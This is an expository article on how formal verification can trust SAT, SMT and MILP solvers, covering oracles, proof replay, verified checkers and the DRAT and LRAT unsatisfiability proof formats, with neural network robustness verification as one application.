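# Trusting automated solvers in formal verification, from SAT and BDDs to neural networks

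## What solvers decide and what it means to trust one

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to establish that a system, such as a circuit, a program or a neural network, has a stated property. The proofs often involve far more cases than a person could work through, so engineers translate the question into a formula and pass it to a solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a formula or a set of constraints has a solution. Hardware and software designers have worked this way for decades. Neural networks came later. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) credits Pulina and Tacchella with the first encoding of a network as constraints for verification, in 2010. In all these uses, the final claim depends on the answer of a large, heavily optimised program that usually nobody has proved correct, so accepting that answer needs a justification.

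### Satisfiability and the violation query

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of values to its variables makes it true, and unsatisfiable if no assignment does. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (¬p ∨ r) is satisfiable because it is true when p is true, q is false and r is true. The formula (p ∨ q) ∧ ¬p ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable because it requires at least one of p and q to be true and both to be false.

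A formula is valid if every assignment makes it true, so a formula F is valid exactly when ¬F is unsatisfiable. A program that only looks for solutions can therefore prove claims. The user negates the claim and runs the solver on the negation. Any solution is a counterexample to the claim, and if there is no solution, the claim holds. Weber, in *Using a SAT Solver as a Fast Decision Procedure for Propositional Logic*, used this method to connect the solver zChaff to Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of the proofs users build in it. In Weber's tests, zChaff produced counterexamples to seven unprovable conjectures on which Isabelle's existing procedures ran out of memory or gave no answer within an hour.

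For a neural network, the property usually has two parts: a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. If f is the function that the network computes, the property is

for every x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)),

and, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, a verifier looks for an input x with

P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x)).

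The second formula is the violation query. It has a solution exactly when the property fails, so "unsatisfiable" means the property holds. Albarghouthi gives an example from a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. The precondition is that the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, while the network's own aircraft is fast. The postcondition is that the score for taking no action is below 1,500. The violation query combines the precondition with a score of 1,500 or more.

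Four kinds of solver do this work. A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and returns either a satisfying assignment or "unsatisfiable". An SMT solver (satisfiability modulo theories) does the same for formulas that may also contain statements from a theory such as linear arithmetic, for example x + 3y ≤ 10. An LP solver (linear programming) takes linear constraints over real-valued variables, usually with a linear quantity to minimise or maximise, and returns a best solution, or "infeasible" if the constraints have no solution. A MILP solver (mixed-integer linear programming) does the same, except that some variables must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 and 1 can then represent a choice between two cases.

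### Why the two answers differ

Anyone can check a claimed solution by substitution: put the values into the formula and evaluate it. It makes no difference how the solver found the values or how many bugs it contains. The bare word "unsatisfiable" offers nothing to substitute. Weber's small example shows the difference:

(¬v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₃) ∧ (v₁ ∨ v₂) ∧ (¬v₂ ∨ v₃)

This formula has three variables, so a reader can try all eight assignments and see that each one fails. With 300 variables there would be about 10⁹⁰ assignments, so a logical argument works better than enumeration. Since ¬v₁ ∨ v₂ and v₁ ∨ v₂ must both hold, v₂ has to be true whatever v₁ is. But then ¬v₂ ∨ ¬v₃ forces v₃ to be false and ¬v₂ ∨ v₃ forces it to be true. An argument of this kind, written in a fixed format, is called a certificate. It is produced with the verdict, and a separate, simpler program called the checker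 can use it to confirm the verdict.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) makes the general case for programs that produce such evidence. It describes the user of an ordinary program as "at the mercy of the program". Its introductory example is colouring the points of a graph with two colours so that every edge joins points of different colours. If a colouring exists, the colouring is the evidence. If none exists, the program can return a cycle with an odd number of edges. Colours must alternate along the cycle, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The user only needs to see that this cycle rules out a colouring, and need not know that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle.

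So a negative answer can be as easy to check as a positive one if the right evidence exists and the program supplies it. For neural networks, this evidence is harder to obtain. Deciding whether a property holds is NP-complete even for simple networks, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that a proof of safety needs a more complicated certificate and checker than a counterexample does.

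The organisers of the competition for neural network verifiers generally do not know the true answer to a problem in advance (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it. If the output violates the property, every tool that reported "holds" loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. The penalty deters false "holds" verdicts, but the procedure exposes one only if some competitor finds a counterexample. If none does, the false verdict scores as correct.

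### Soundness, completeness and the trusted base

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two standard criteria, soundness and completeness, for a verifier that can return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property being checked holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Neither is worth much alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. The paper also mentions a more realistic complete program, which searches for a counterexample by trial and returns "true" when it finds none. This program accepts every network that has the property, but also every network whose faults it misses. Soundness is what matters for safety, because an incomplete tool only leaves some true properties unproved.

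"Sound" and "complete" also describe encodings, which translate a network and a property into a violation query. In Albarghouthi's usage, the encoding of a network is sound if every behaviour of the network is a solution of the formula, and complete if every solution of the formula is a behaviour of the network. An encoding that is sound but incomplete is an over-approximation, which allows every real behaviour and possibly more. If this larger set contains no violation, neither does the network, but a violation in the larger set may be a false alarm.

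The trusted base of a claim is everything that must be correct for the claim to be true. When a tool reports "verified" without evidence, the trusted base includes the program that wrote the formula, the solver, and the compiler and hardware that ran them. A certificate replaces the solver in this list with a checker, which is an improvement if the checker is much smaller. McConnell and colleagues observe that a full proof of a program's correctness would strictly also have to cover the processor, operating system and compiler. They also observe that a checker is usually simple enough to prove correct formally, even when proving the original program correct is impractical. The alternative is to accept the solver as an oracle, an external tool whose answer a proof system takes without checking. Weber warns that a bug in the solver zChaff could then lead Isabelle to accept contradictory theorems.

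### ReLU networks and local robustness

A neural network of the kind that solvers handle best is a function from a list of real numbers to another list of real numbers, built in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum z. In a ReLU network (for "rectified linear unit") that function is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

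ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative values with 0. A ReLU neuron thus has two linear cases, so linear arithmetic with case distinctions can describe the network exactly. The difficulty is the number of cases, since k neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations. A neuron is called stable if its sum keeps the same sign for every input under consideration, and unstable otherwise. Stable neurons need no case distinction.

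When the network is a classifier, each output is the score of one label, and the label with the highest score is the result. No one can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi points out, so verification turns to narrower properties that people can state. The most studied of these is local robustness: every input within distance ε of a given input x keeps the label of x. If c is that label and fⱼ is the score of label j, the property is

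for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, and for every label j: f_c(x′) ≥ fⱼ(x′).

Here ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single component. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, with each pixel's brightness between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 means every pixel may change by up to 0.1 independently of the rest. In the violation query, the solver searches this region for an x′ such that fⱼ(x′) > f_c(x′) for some other label j.

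A classifier with one numeric input shows both outcomes. Let label A have the score max(0, 2x + 1) and label B always have the score 2. At x = 1 the scores are 3 and 2, so the label is A. With ε = 0.4, x′ ranges from 0.6 to 1.4 and the score of A never falls below 2.2, so the violation query is unsatisfiable and the network is robust at x = 1 for this ε. With ε = 0.6, x′ = 0.4 is also allowed. There the score of A drops to 1.8 and the label changes to B, so the query is satisfiable. Neither result shows whether A was the right label for x = 1, or how the network behaves on inputs outside the region.

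MIPVerify, a widely used network verifier, poses this question to a MILP solver. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), it takes a classifier, an input, the input's class and ε. It either reports that the network is robust in the region or returns an adversarial example, which is an input with a different label. Its running time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. The same paper calls MIPVerify sound and complete. *When to Trust AI* (2023) gives the usual reason for this description, which is that the constraints represent the network exactly. That argument holds for an ideal solver, but a real one may use heuristics that break soundness, so Szász and colleagues write more cautiously of methods "claimed to be both sound and complete".

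### Rounding and the order of a sum

So far f has been a function on the real numbers. Computers mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits together with an exponent, and they round any result that does not fit. In the 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between them, and the default rounding rule gives 2⁵³. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

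(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

In the 32-bit format, the usual one for neural networks, the same thing happens from 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. Few trained networks contain weights that large, and with ordinary weights the discrepancies are tiny. But a proof covers every input in a region, including those where two scores are almost equal and a tiny error can change the label.

Rounding can make a solver's verdict wrong in two ways. Many solvers compute in floating point, so an "infeasible" result may come from a rounding error. The network also runs in floating point after verification, so a verdict that is correct for the real-number function may be false for the program. Szász and colleagues describe this gap as the difference between theoretical and practical soundness.

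### From the network to the running program

A claim that a network is "verified" thus passes through a chain of steps: network, encoding, solver, verdict, certificate and deployed program.

The chain begins with the network that the developers trained. Most verifiers read it from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified, so the file may not represent the function that the developers trained.

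The encoding combines this file with the property to produce a violation query, which should have a solution exactly when the property fails. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard this has been to establish. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard language for such queries, had no formal definition of its syntax or meaning, and tools implemented incompatible variants of it. ONNX still has no formal definition of its meaning either. Users of version 1.0 also had to negate the property by hand, and a mistake in doing so produces a query about a different property.

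Trusting a solver means trusting that a query it reports as unsatisfiable has no solution in exact arithmetic. To interpret a "verified" verdict, we also need to know which network, which inputs and which kind of arithmetic it covers. If there is a certificate, we need to know whether it proves that this very query is unsatisfiable and what reason there is to trust the checker.

The last question is whether the deployed program computes the function that the verifier analysed. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, most publications on network verification assume that it does, although an ONNX file does not fix the order in which the program adds numbers.

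## Four ways to accept a solver's answer into a proof

A solver's verdict is often one step in a longer proof. For example, an engineer may prove that a processor is correct if its adder is, then use a SAT solver to verify the adder. People usually build the longer proof in an interactive theorem prover such as Isabelle, HOL4, Coq or Lean, which checks each step. Designers of these provers have used four methods to accept a step from an outside program. The methods differ in what they add to the trusted base and in how much work they require.

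### The LCF kernel and the de Bruijn criterion

Many provers follow a design that Robin Milner conceived for Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s. In this design, "theorem" is a data type of the programming language underneath the prover. Any part of the program can read a theorem, but only one small module, the kernel, can create one. The kernel offers a short list of functions, and each function carries out one rule of logic. With Γ ⊢ A meaning that A follows from the assumptions Γ, one kernel function in Isabelle takes the two theorems

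Γ₁ ⊢ A ⇒ B and Γ₂ ⊢ A

and returns

Γ₁ ∪ Γ₂ ⊢ B.

Every proof procedure must call such functions to obtain its theorems. A buggy procedure may fail or prove something the user did not want, but it cannot create a false theorem as long as the kernel and the language's type system are correct. The prover does not need to store the proof, because only the kernel can build theorems.

A prover that meets the de Bruijn criterion achieves a similar result by writing out a complete proof, which a small separate program checks. Sceptics can write their own checker. Amjad, in *Propositional Simplification With BDDs and SAT Solvers*, gives Coq as an example and compares its checker to an LCF kernel. Isabelle can work both ways because its kernel can record every primitive inference for a separate checker.

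Neither design has a rule that turns the bare word "unsatisfiable" into a theorem.

### Accepting the answer as an oracle

The quickest way to accept a solver's answer is to add a rule that admits it as a theorem. Isabelle's manual defines an oracle as "a function that produces axioms on the fly". The user supplies a function that calls the solver and returns a statement. The kernel accepts that statement as a theorem without proof and tags it with the oracle's name.

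Every theorem derived from a tagged theorem inherits the tag. The documentation of *mk_oracle_thm*, the HOL4 function that creates tagged theorems, illustrates this with a deliberately absurd oracle called SimonSays. The oracle asserts ∀x. x, which means that every statement is true. The kernel can legitimately substitute "false" for x and derive falsity as a theorem, but the printed result lists SimonSays among its oracles. If the user combines this theorem with one from a second oracle, the result lists both. Nobody can remove a tag, so an untagged theorem comes entirely from HOL's own inference rules.

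Isabelle can list every oracle a theorem depends on, including those used in lemmas several steps back. The list also shows skipped proofs, because Isabelle treats each one as an oracle call.

ACL2, a prover based on a dialect of Lisp, tracks trust by file. Before a file can install an unverified external tool as a proof procedure, the file's author must declare a trust tag, which ACL2 stores in its record of the checked file. PVS has built-in decision procedures for equality and linear arithmetic, and its developers at one time added a BDD-based model checker in the same way. Proofs that use the built-in procedures need no special mark, so users trust these procedures as they trust the rest of PVS.

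An oracle takes no computing time beyond the solver's own, but it adds the solver and everything that connects it to the prover to the trusted base. The Isabelle manual revision *tuned section "Oracles"* (2008) makes the user responsible for judging whether the tool is trustworthy enough for the application, and warns that the link between the two programs is a typical source of errors. Isabelle guarantees only that the statement is well-formed.

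### Replaying the solver's proof

The solver can stay outside the trusted base if it writes down how it reached its verdict. SAT solvers can justify "unsatisfiable" with a single rule called resolution:

from P ∨ x and Q ∨ ¬x, derive P ∨ Q.

In the four-clause example of the previous section, resolving v₁ ∨ v₂ with ¬v₁ ∨ v₂ gives v₂, and three more steps lead to a contradiction. In Weber's connection between zChaff and Isabelle, the solver records which clauses it combined, and Isabelle repeats the steps through its kernel. If a step is invalid, Isabelle produces no theorem.

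The main drawback is speed. Weber's first version was several orders of magnitude slower than a stand-alone checker written in C++. It kept the whole problem in one theorem, so each resolution step had to rewrite all of it. Every reordering of a clause also needed a proof, because a SAT solver treats a clause as a set, while Isabelle treats p ∨ q and q ∨ p as different formulas.

Weber, in *Efficiently Checking Propositional Resolution Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, removed both problems by storing each clause as a theorem of its own:

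p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙ, ¬p₁, …, ¬pₙ ⊢ False.

This means that the clause and the negations of all its literals cannot all be true together. The kernel already treats the assumptions to the left of ⊢ as a set, so their order and repetition no longer matter. With this representation, Isabelle could check proofs with millions of resolution steps in reasonable time.

Some procedures do not produce proofs that a kernel can replay at reasonable speed. Harrison (2013), in *Combination and certification of proof tools*, reports that for quantified Boolean formulas, which add "for all" and "there exists" to propositional logic, checking can be several orders of magnitude slower than solving. He also lists BDD-based model checking among the methods that seem hard to certify.

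Sometimes the prover can use an untrusted tool to find an answer and then confirm it by other means. To prove that 2³² + 1 is not prime, Harrison lets an external program find the factors 641 and 6,700,417, and the prover only has to multiply them. Amjad uses a BDD program to rewrite a formula t into a standard form t′. A SAT solver then shows that ¬(t ⇔ t′) is unsatisfiable, and the prover replays that proof. A bug in the BDD program can waste time, but it cannot produce a false theorem. On random formulas with only 15 variables and 300 connectives, both Amjad's method and HOL4's own conversion ran out of memory.

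### Running a verified checker

Replay is slow partly because the kernel builds a new theorem for every step. A technique called reflection needs only one general theorem about a checking program. The developers write the checker as a function inside the prover and prove

for every formula F and certificate c: check(F, c) = true ⇒ F is unsatisfiable.

For a particular F and c, the prover then computes check(F, c). If the result is "true", the general theorem supplies the conclusion.

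Lean's bv_decide works this way for statements about bit-vectors, which are numbers with a fixed count of binary digits, as in a processor. According to Lean's documentation, it proceeds as follows:

1. It assumes the negation of the goal, simplifies it, and represents it as data that a Lean program can process.
2. A "bit-blaster" replaces each number by its separate bits and each operation by a circuit. A proof in Lean shows that the circuit has the same meaning as the original expression.
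3. bv_decide converts the circuit into clauses and passes them to the SAT solver CaDiCaL.
4. If CaDiCaL finds a solution, the user sees a counterexample. Otherwise CaDiCaL returns a certificate in a format called LRAT.
5. A checker with a soundness proof in Lean confirms the certificate, and bv_decide combines the results into a proof of the goal.

CaDiCaL is therefore outside the trusted base. A debugging option skips the certificate check and in effect makes bv_decide use CaDiCaL as an oracle.

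Lean's kernel could in principle compute the check itself, but Henrik Böving, one of the developers of bv_decide, has explained that it is far too slow. The check repeats the bit-blasting, which relies on hash tables with up to hundreds of thousands of entries. Lean instead compiles the check to machine code and runs it. If the result is "true", Lean adds an axiom that asserts this result. This method, called native evaluation, adds the Lean compiler to the trusted base, along with any hand-written code that the compiler substitutes for Lean definitions.

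Böving gave this explanation in a discussion about how much that axiom could hide. At the time, every native evaluation appeared under the same general axiom. Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, showed how to abuse it. His example defines a constant as false, then misuses a compiler setting so that the compiled program treats the constant as true. He derives falsity from this mismatch and redefines bv_decide to use the result. The list of axioms behind the fake proof contains only the general axiom, which a genuine bv_decide proof would also need. Such an attack requires intent, but Carneiro also complained that readers of ordinary projects could not easily distinguish bv_decide's computations from any others.

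Breitner (2026), in *Heads up*, announced a change that gives each native evaluation its own named axiom, so a reader can trace the axiom to the place in the proof that introduced it. The compiler is still part of the trusted base. Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, started a discussion about `native_decide`, Lean's general command for native evaluation. In that discussion, Robin Arnez suggested defining a compiler bug as a fault that lets a user prove `False` with this command. Meiburg (2025), in *idea*, reported second-hand that a few mathematicians do not accept proofs that use `native_decide`.

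Developers can also extract a verified checker from the prover as a separate program, as they have done for SAT certificates. The trusted base then includes the code generator, the compiler and the code that reads the input files. The program prints a verdict, and turning that verdict into a theorem in the prover again requires an oracle. Developers have also used the prover Imandra to build a verified checker for neural-network certificates.

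### Proving the solver itself correct

If a solver has been proved correct, its answers need no certificates. IsaSAT, a SAT solver that Mathias Fleury and colleagues developed in Isabelle, has a correctness proof that covers every set of clauses it may receive, so the user does not have to store or check evidence for each answer. The user still has to trust the compiler, the code that reads the input, and the tool that turns the Isabelle definitions into executable code.

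Verifying the solver itself takes a great deal of proof work, because the correctness proof has to cover the intricate data structures that fast SAT solvers constantly modify. A new technique that affects the reasoning needs a new proof, so a verified solver tends to be slower than its unverified competitors. But a checker's soundness proof remains valid however the solver changes. When Weber added a second solver, MiniSat, to Isabelle, he mainly had to adapt the program that reads the proof files.

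| Method | What it adds to the trusted base | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Solver, translation and the link between the programs | No check of the answer | Oracles in Isabelle and HOL4 |
| Replay | Nothing, if the kernel also proves the translation | Slow checking; the solver must write a proof | zChaff in Isabelle |
| Verified checker | Compiler, and for extracted code also the code generator and file reader | A soundness proof for the checker; the solver must write a certificate | bv_decide in Lean |
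| Verified solver | Code generator, compiler and file reader | A long correctness proof and a slower solver | IsaSAT |

### The translation between prover and solver

All four methods depend on a translation from the prover's logic to the solver's input, and a correct solver does not protect against mistakes in that translation. Suppose a user tries to prove p ⇒ q for arbitrary p and q, which is not a valid claim. Its negation, p ∧ ¬q, is satisfied when p is true and q is false. SAT solvers read variables as numbers. If the translator gives p and q the same number by mistake, the solver receives x ∧ ¬x and correctly reports "unsatisfiable". An oracle would then turn p ⇒ q into a theorem, and the user could derive falsity from it.

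Replay can catch this mistake. The solver's proof resolves x with ¬x, but the kernel holds the clauses p and ¬q, which do not resolve, so the replay fails. For this protection the kernel also has to prove that its clauses follow from the original claim. In Weber's system, the conversion into clauses produces a theorem that relates the two formulas. That theorem needs care, because efficient conversions introduce extra variables as abbreviations. Amjad's example replaces

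((p ∧ ¬q) ∨ p) ∧ ¬p

by

(v₀ ⇔ p ∧ ¬q) ∧ (v₀ ∨ p) ∧ ¬p.

Neither of these formulas can be true, since each requires both p and ¬p. But when an original formula can be true, a wrong value for an abbreviation can make the new formula false, so the two are not equivalent in general. The prover has to show that the original formula is true exactly when some choice of values for the abbreviations makes the new one true.

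IsaSAT's theorem starts from the clauses, so a user who begins with a richer statement needs a separate argument that the clauses represent it. In bv_decide, the proof about the bit-blaster supplies that argument.

The prover can check the translation only from the formal statement onward, so no kernel can check whether that statement describes the circuit that the factory builds. In Harrison's example from Intel, one proof shows that a sine function is correct if the processor's multiply-and-add operation is, and another verifies that operation at the level of logic gates. The two proofs come from different provers and do not share a specification of the operation, so someone still has to establish that both describe the same one.

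### The argument over oracles

Speed is the most practical argument for oracles, because the solver does not need to record its reasoning and the prover does not need to check it. For procedures without usable certificates, an oracle may be the only way to get the result. Harrison prefers checkable proofs, but he grants that importing bare results is easier and still useful.

Supporters can also point out that engineers have long run popular solvers on large numbers of problems, and that the bugs they find get fixed. This is better evidence of reliability on ordinary inputs than on unusual ones, and users can easily miss a false "unsatisfiable".

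An answer gains further support if several solvers agree on it. Suppose each of two solvers wrongly reports "unsatisfiable" on one problem in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one in 100 million. Independence is doubtful, however, because many solvers share algorithms and some share code. If both solvers read the same file, their agreement is also no evidence that the translation is correct.

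The argument against oracles is that a single wrong answer can make the prover's logic inconsistent. Every statement then becomes a theorem, including both "this circuit is correct" and "this circuit is not correct". Even if engineers do not look for contradictions, the damage may spread beyond the few results they knowingly base on a false lemma, because provers contain automatic procedures that search for useful lemmas and can use a false one without anyone noticing.

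Tagging limits this damage because it shows which theorems depend on an oracle. When developers find a bug in a solver, they can prove the affected theorems again, while the untagged theorems remain as reliable as before. Developers can also use an oracle during development and replace it with a checked proof later.

A tag does not make the answer more likely to be true, and its usefulness depends on how much it records. If it records only the solver's name, it does not show which of a thousand calls went wrong. Isabelle can also record the position and statement of each call, and Lean's separate axioms serve a similar purpose. In Carneiro's discussion, Shreyas Srinivas criticised Veil, a verification tool built on Lean, for marking results from an SMT solver with the same placeholder that Lean users put in unfinished proofs, so that telling the two apart in a large project takes extra work.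 If an engineer copies a theorem into a safety report, the reader will learn about its oracles only if the engineer also copies the list of them.

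## SAT solvers and proofs of unsatisfiability

The SAT Competition compares SAT solvers on a common set of problems. In 2009 its organisers warned that "An UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable" (SAT Competition, *SAT 2009 Competition*, 2009). Only the "satisfiable" answers were certain, because a program had tested each solution. The organisers checked an "unsatisfiable" answer only by looking for another solver that had found a solution to the same problem. The competition for neural network verifiers still exposes false verdicts this way. Since 2016, solvers in the main track of the SAT Competition have had to supply a proof with every "unsatisfiable" answer (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024). This requirement was practical because the usual solving method already derives the material for a proof as it runs.

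### Clause learning

SAT solvers work on clauses. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a series of literals joined by "or", and a solution must make every clause true. Each of the four possible assignments to a and b makes one of these clauses false:

1. a ∨ b
2. ¬a ∨ b
3. a ∨ ¬b
4. ¬a ∨ ¬b

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver chooses a value for a variable and then applies unit propagation, which sets the remaining literal of a clause to true when all the others are false. When propagation makes every literal of a clause false, the solver has reached a conflict. It traces the conflict back to the choices that caused it, adds a new clause that forbids this combination of choices, undoes some of those choices, and continues.

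Suppose the solver first sets b to false. Clause 1 then forces a to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The choice of b alone caused this conflict, so the solver learns the one-literal clause b. With b true, clause 3 forces a to be true, which makes clause 4 false. This second conflict does not depend on any choice, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

A fast solver contains a lot of code that decides which variable to try next, which learned clauses to discard and when to restart the search. Errors in these decisions can slow the solver down, but they cannot make a refutation wrong if every learned clause is justified. A checker can therefore ignore most of what the solver does.

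### Reverse unit propagation

A learned clause c is justified if every solution of the existing clauses F also makes c true. The usual test, reverse unit propagation (RUP), sets every literal of c to false and applies unit propagation to F. If this produces a conflict, no assignment can satisfy F and make c false, so c follows from F. According to *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025), conflict clauses from CDCL pass this test, as do clauses from many of the techniques that solvers use to simplify a formula.

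To produce a proof, the solver only has to write each clause to a file as it learns it. The last entry is the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never be true. The checker applies the RUP test to each entry in turn and adds the clause to F if it passes.

The intermediate clauses are necessary because unit propagation alone is a weak form of reasoning. In the example, the empty clause fails the test on clauses 1 to 4 because each of them has two literals, which leaves nothing to propagate without an assumption. Once the proof adds the clause b, propagation reaches the contradiction immediately.

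### What DRAT adds

DRAT (deletion resolution asymmetric tautology) has been the standard proof format in the competition since 2014. It extends lists of RUP clauses in two ways. The first is deletion. The solver records which clauses it has discarded so that the checker can discard them too, which saves memory and speeds up propagation.

The second is a rule for clauses that do not follow from F. Solvers sometimes introduce a new variable x as an abbreviation for an expression such as a ∧ b. The definition of x then includes the clause ¬x ∨ a, which does not follow from a formula that never mentions x, since x could be true while a is false. But adding the clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because any solution of the old formula remains a solution if x gets a suitable value.

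The RAT rule (resolution asymmetric tautology) covers such cases. It permits a clause c if c contains a literal l such that, for every clause d in F that contains ¬l, resolving c with d on l gives a clause that passes the RUP test. Suppose a solution of F makes c false. Changing l to true makes c true and can make only clauses that contain ¬l false. Each such clause d has another true literal, because the resolved clause follows from F, so the solution satisfies it, and all its literals from c are false. The changed assignment therefore satisfies both F and c.

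For ¬x ∨ a, the literal l is ¬x. No clause contains x yet, so ¬x ∨ a passes with nothing to test, and ¬x ∨ b passes for the same reason. For the last clause of the definition, x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b, l is x. Resolving this clause with ¬x ∨ a gives ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ a, and resolving it with ¬x ∨ b gives ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ b. Both results are always true, so the clause passes. Solvers based on binary decision diagrams, which represent formulas as graphs, can use the same rule to write proofs.

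Every step in a DRAT proof preserves satisfiability. Adding a RUP or RAT clause leaves at least one solution if there was one before, and deleting a clause only removes a restriction. If the original formula had a solution, the final set of clauses would have one too. But the final set contains the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, so the original formula has no solution.

Clausal proofs replaced resolution proofs like those zChaff writes. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* explains that recent participants had found resolution proofs too complicated to produce and too large to store. Clausal proofs could still be very large, and a few runs in 2014 produced more than 100 gigabytes.

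### How LRAT removes the search

A DRAT proof does not identify the clauses that lead to the conflict, so the checker has to search for them, possibly among millions. Searching quickly requires some of the same intricate data structures that a solver uses. The LRAT format avoids the search by numbering the clauses and attaching hints to each new one. The hints are the numbers of the clauses to use in propagation, in order, and the last one identifies the clause that becomes false.

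Proof files write variables as numbers, use a minus sign for negation and mark the end of each list with 0. If a is 1 and b is 2, the proof for the four clauses has two lines:

5 2 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0

The first line adds clause 5, which contains only the literal b, and lists clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The checker assumes that b is false. Clause 1 (a ∨ b) then forces a to be true, which makes both literals of clause 2 (¬a ∨ b) false, so the checker accepts clause 5. The second line adds clause 6, which is empty, and lists clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. Clause 5 makes b true, clause 3 (a ∨ ¬b) then makes a true, and this makes clause 4 (¬a ∨ ¬b) false, so the checker confirms that the formula is unsatisfiable.

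If the first line had the hints 1 and 3 instead, clause 1 would make a true and clause 3 would then also be true, so the checker would find no conflict and reject the step. Wrong hints can make a checker reject a clause that does follow, but they cannot make it accept an invalid step.

According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), the earlier GRIT format introduced such hints for resolution proofs, and LRAT extended them to the RAT rule. LRAT came with a formally verified checker written in ACL2.

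Nobody has to trust the hints, so an unverified program can supply them. Commonly, the solver writes a DRAT proof, an unverified tool such as DRAT-trim removes irrelevant clauses and adds hints, and a verified checker checks the result. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers, including DRAT-trim. Because of such a defect, a user who relies on DRAT-trim alone may accept a false proof, whereas if a verified checker makes the final check, the defect can at worst lead to a rejection.

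### Errors in solvers and unverified checkers

*Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers* (Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere, 2010) applied fuzzing to SAT solvers and to solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF). Fuzzing runs a program on many randomly generated inputs to provoke failures. The tests exposed crashes, invalid satisfying assignments and wrong satisfiability results. The paper combined fuzzing with delta debugging, which repeatedly removes parts of an input as long as the failure persists, leaving the developer a small formula to study.

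These tests prove that critical defects existed, but they do not show how often a solver errs in practice, because random formulas can differ greatly from those that engineers produce. Solvers have also given wrong answers on competition problems. *Industrial-Strength Certified SAT Solving through Verified SAT Proof Checking* mentions that the solver SATzilla CRAFTED gave incorrect results on several problems in 2007. In the same year, three checkers reported "proof errors" and "program errors" on some problems. The solvers' developers had typically written these checkers themselves, and it remained unclear whether the proofs or the checkers were at fault.

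### From kernel replay to verified checkers

Isabelle's replay of zChaff proofs, described above, avoided this uncertainty because the prover's kernel checked every step. Weber tested the first version on 42 problems from a standard library. Solving and replay together took less than two seconds on 40 of them. The slowest took 726.5 seconds, only a fraction of which was spent in zChaff. Formulas with thousands of clauses were still too large for Isabelle.

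Weber and Amjad later developed faster replay for zChaff and MiniSat proofs in Isabelle and HOL4. Amjad ran the HOL4 version on industrial problems for a comparison by Darbari and colleagues. The longest proof the HOL4 version replayed had 4.1 million resolution steps and took about 126 seconds. The Isabelle version crashed on most of the problems.

Darbari and colleagues instead chose a stand-alone checker, SHRUTI. They wrote its core and proved it correct in Coq, then used Coq's extraction mechanism to turn it into an OCaml program. The core is a function that resolves two clauses, and the soundness theorem shows that the result follows from them. The function cancels only one pair of opposite literals, even when the clauses contain two such pairs. Cancelling both in one step could certify a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. For example, the clauses a ∨ ¬b and ¬a ∨ b are both true whenever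 a and b have the same value, but cancelling a against ¬a and b against ¬b would produce the empty clause.

On the problem with the longest HOL4 proof, SHRUTI checked a proof of 14.8 million steps in 135 seconds. Darbari and colleagues compared the checkers by steps per second because the proofs came from different solvers and the tests ran on different machines. By this measure, SHRUTI was between 1.5 and 32 times as fast as HOL4. It was about 2.5 times slower than Tracecheck, an unverified checker, on identical proofs.

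This speed required some trust in unverified code. The Coq definitions take up 114 lines, but nearly 200 lines of hand-written OCaml read the files and connect the parts. The developers also replaced Coq's unbounded integers with OCaml's machine integers. This made the program seven to ten times faster, but the compiled code no longer used the number type in the Coq proof. SHRUTI stops with an error message if a number exceeds about two billion. When it cannot confirm a solver's proof, it prints "don't know", because a defective proof does not show that the formula has a solution.

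The widely used checker cake_lpr requires users to trust less. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023) developed it in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and its correctness proof extends down to the machine code. It accepts proofs in LRAT and in LPR, an extension whose stronger rule allows shorter proofs. *Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking* (2024) uses a still stronger rule, and the paper's proofs had only 0.4% as many lines as their translations into RAT steps. The paper's checker, proved correct in Lean, runs about as fast as cake_lpr.

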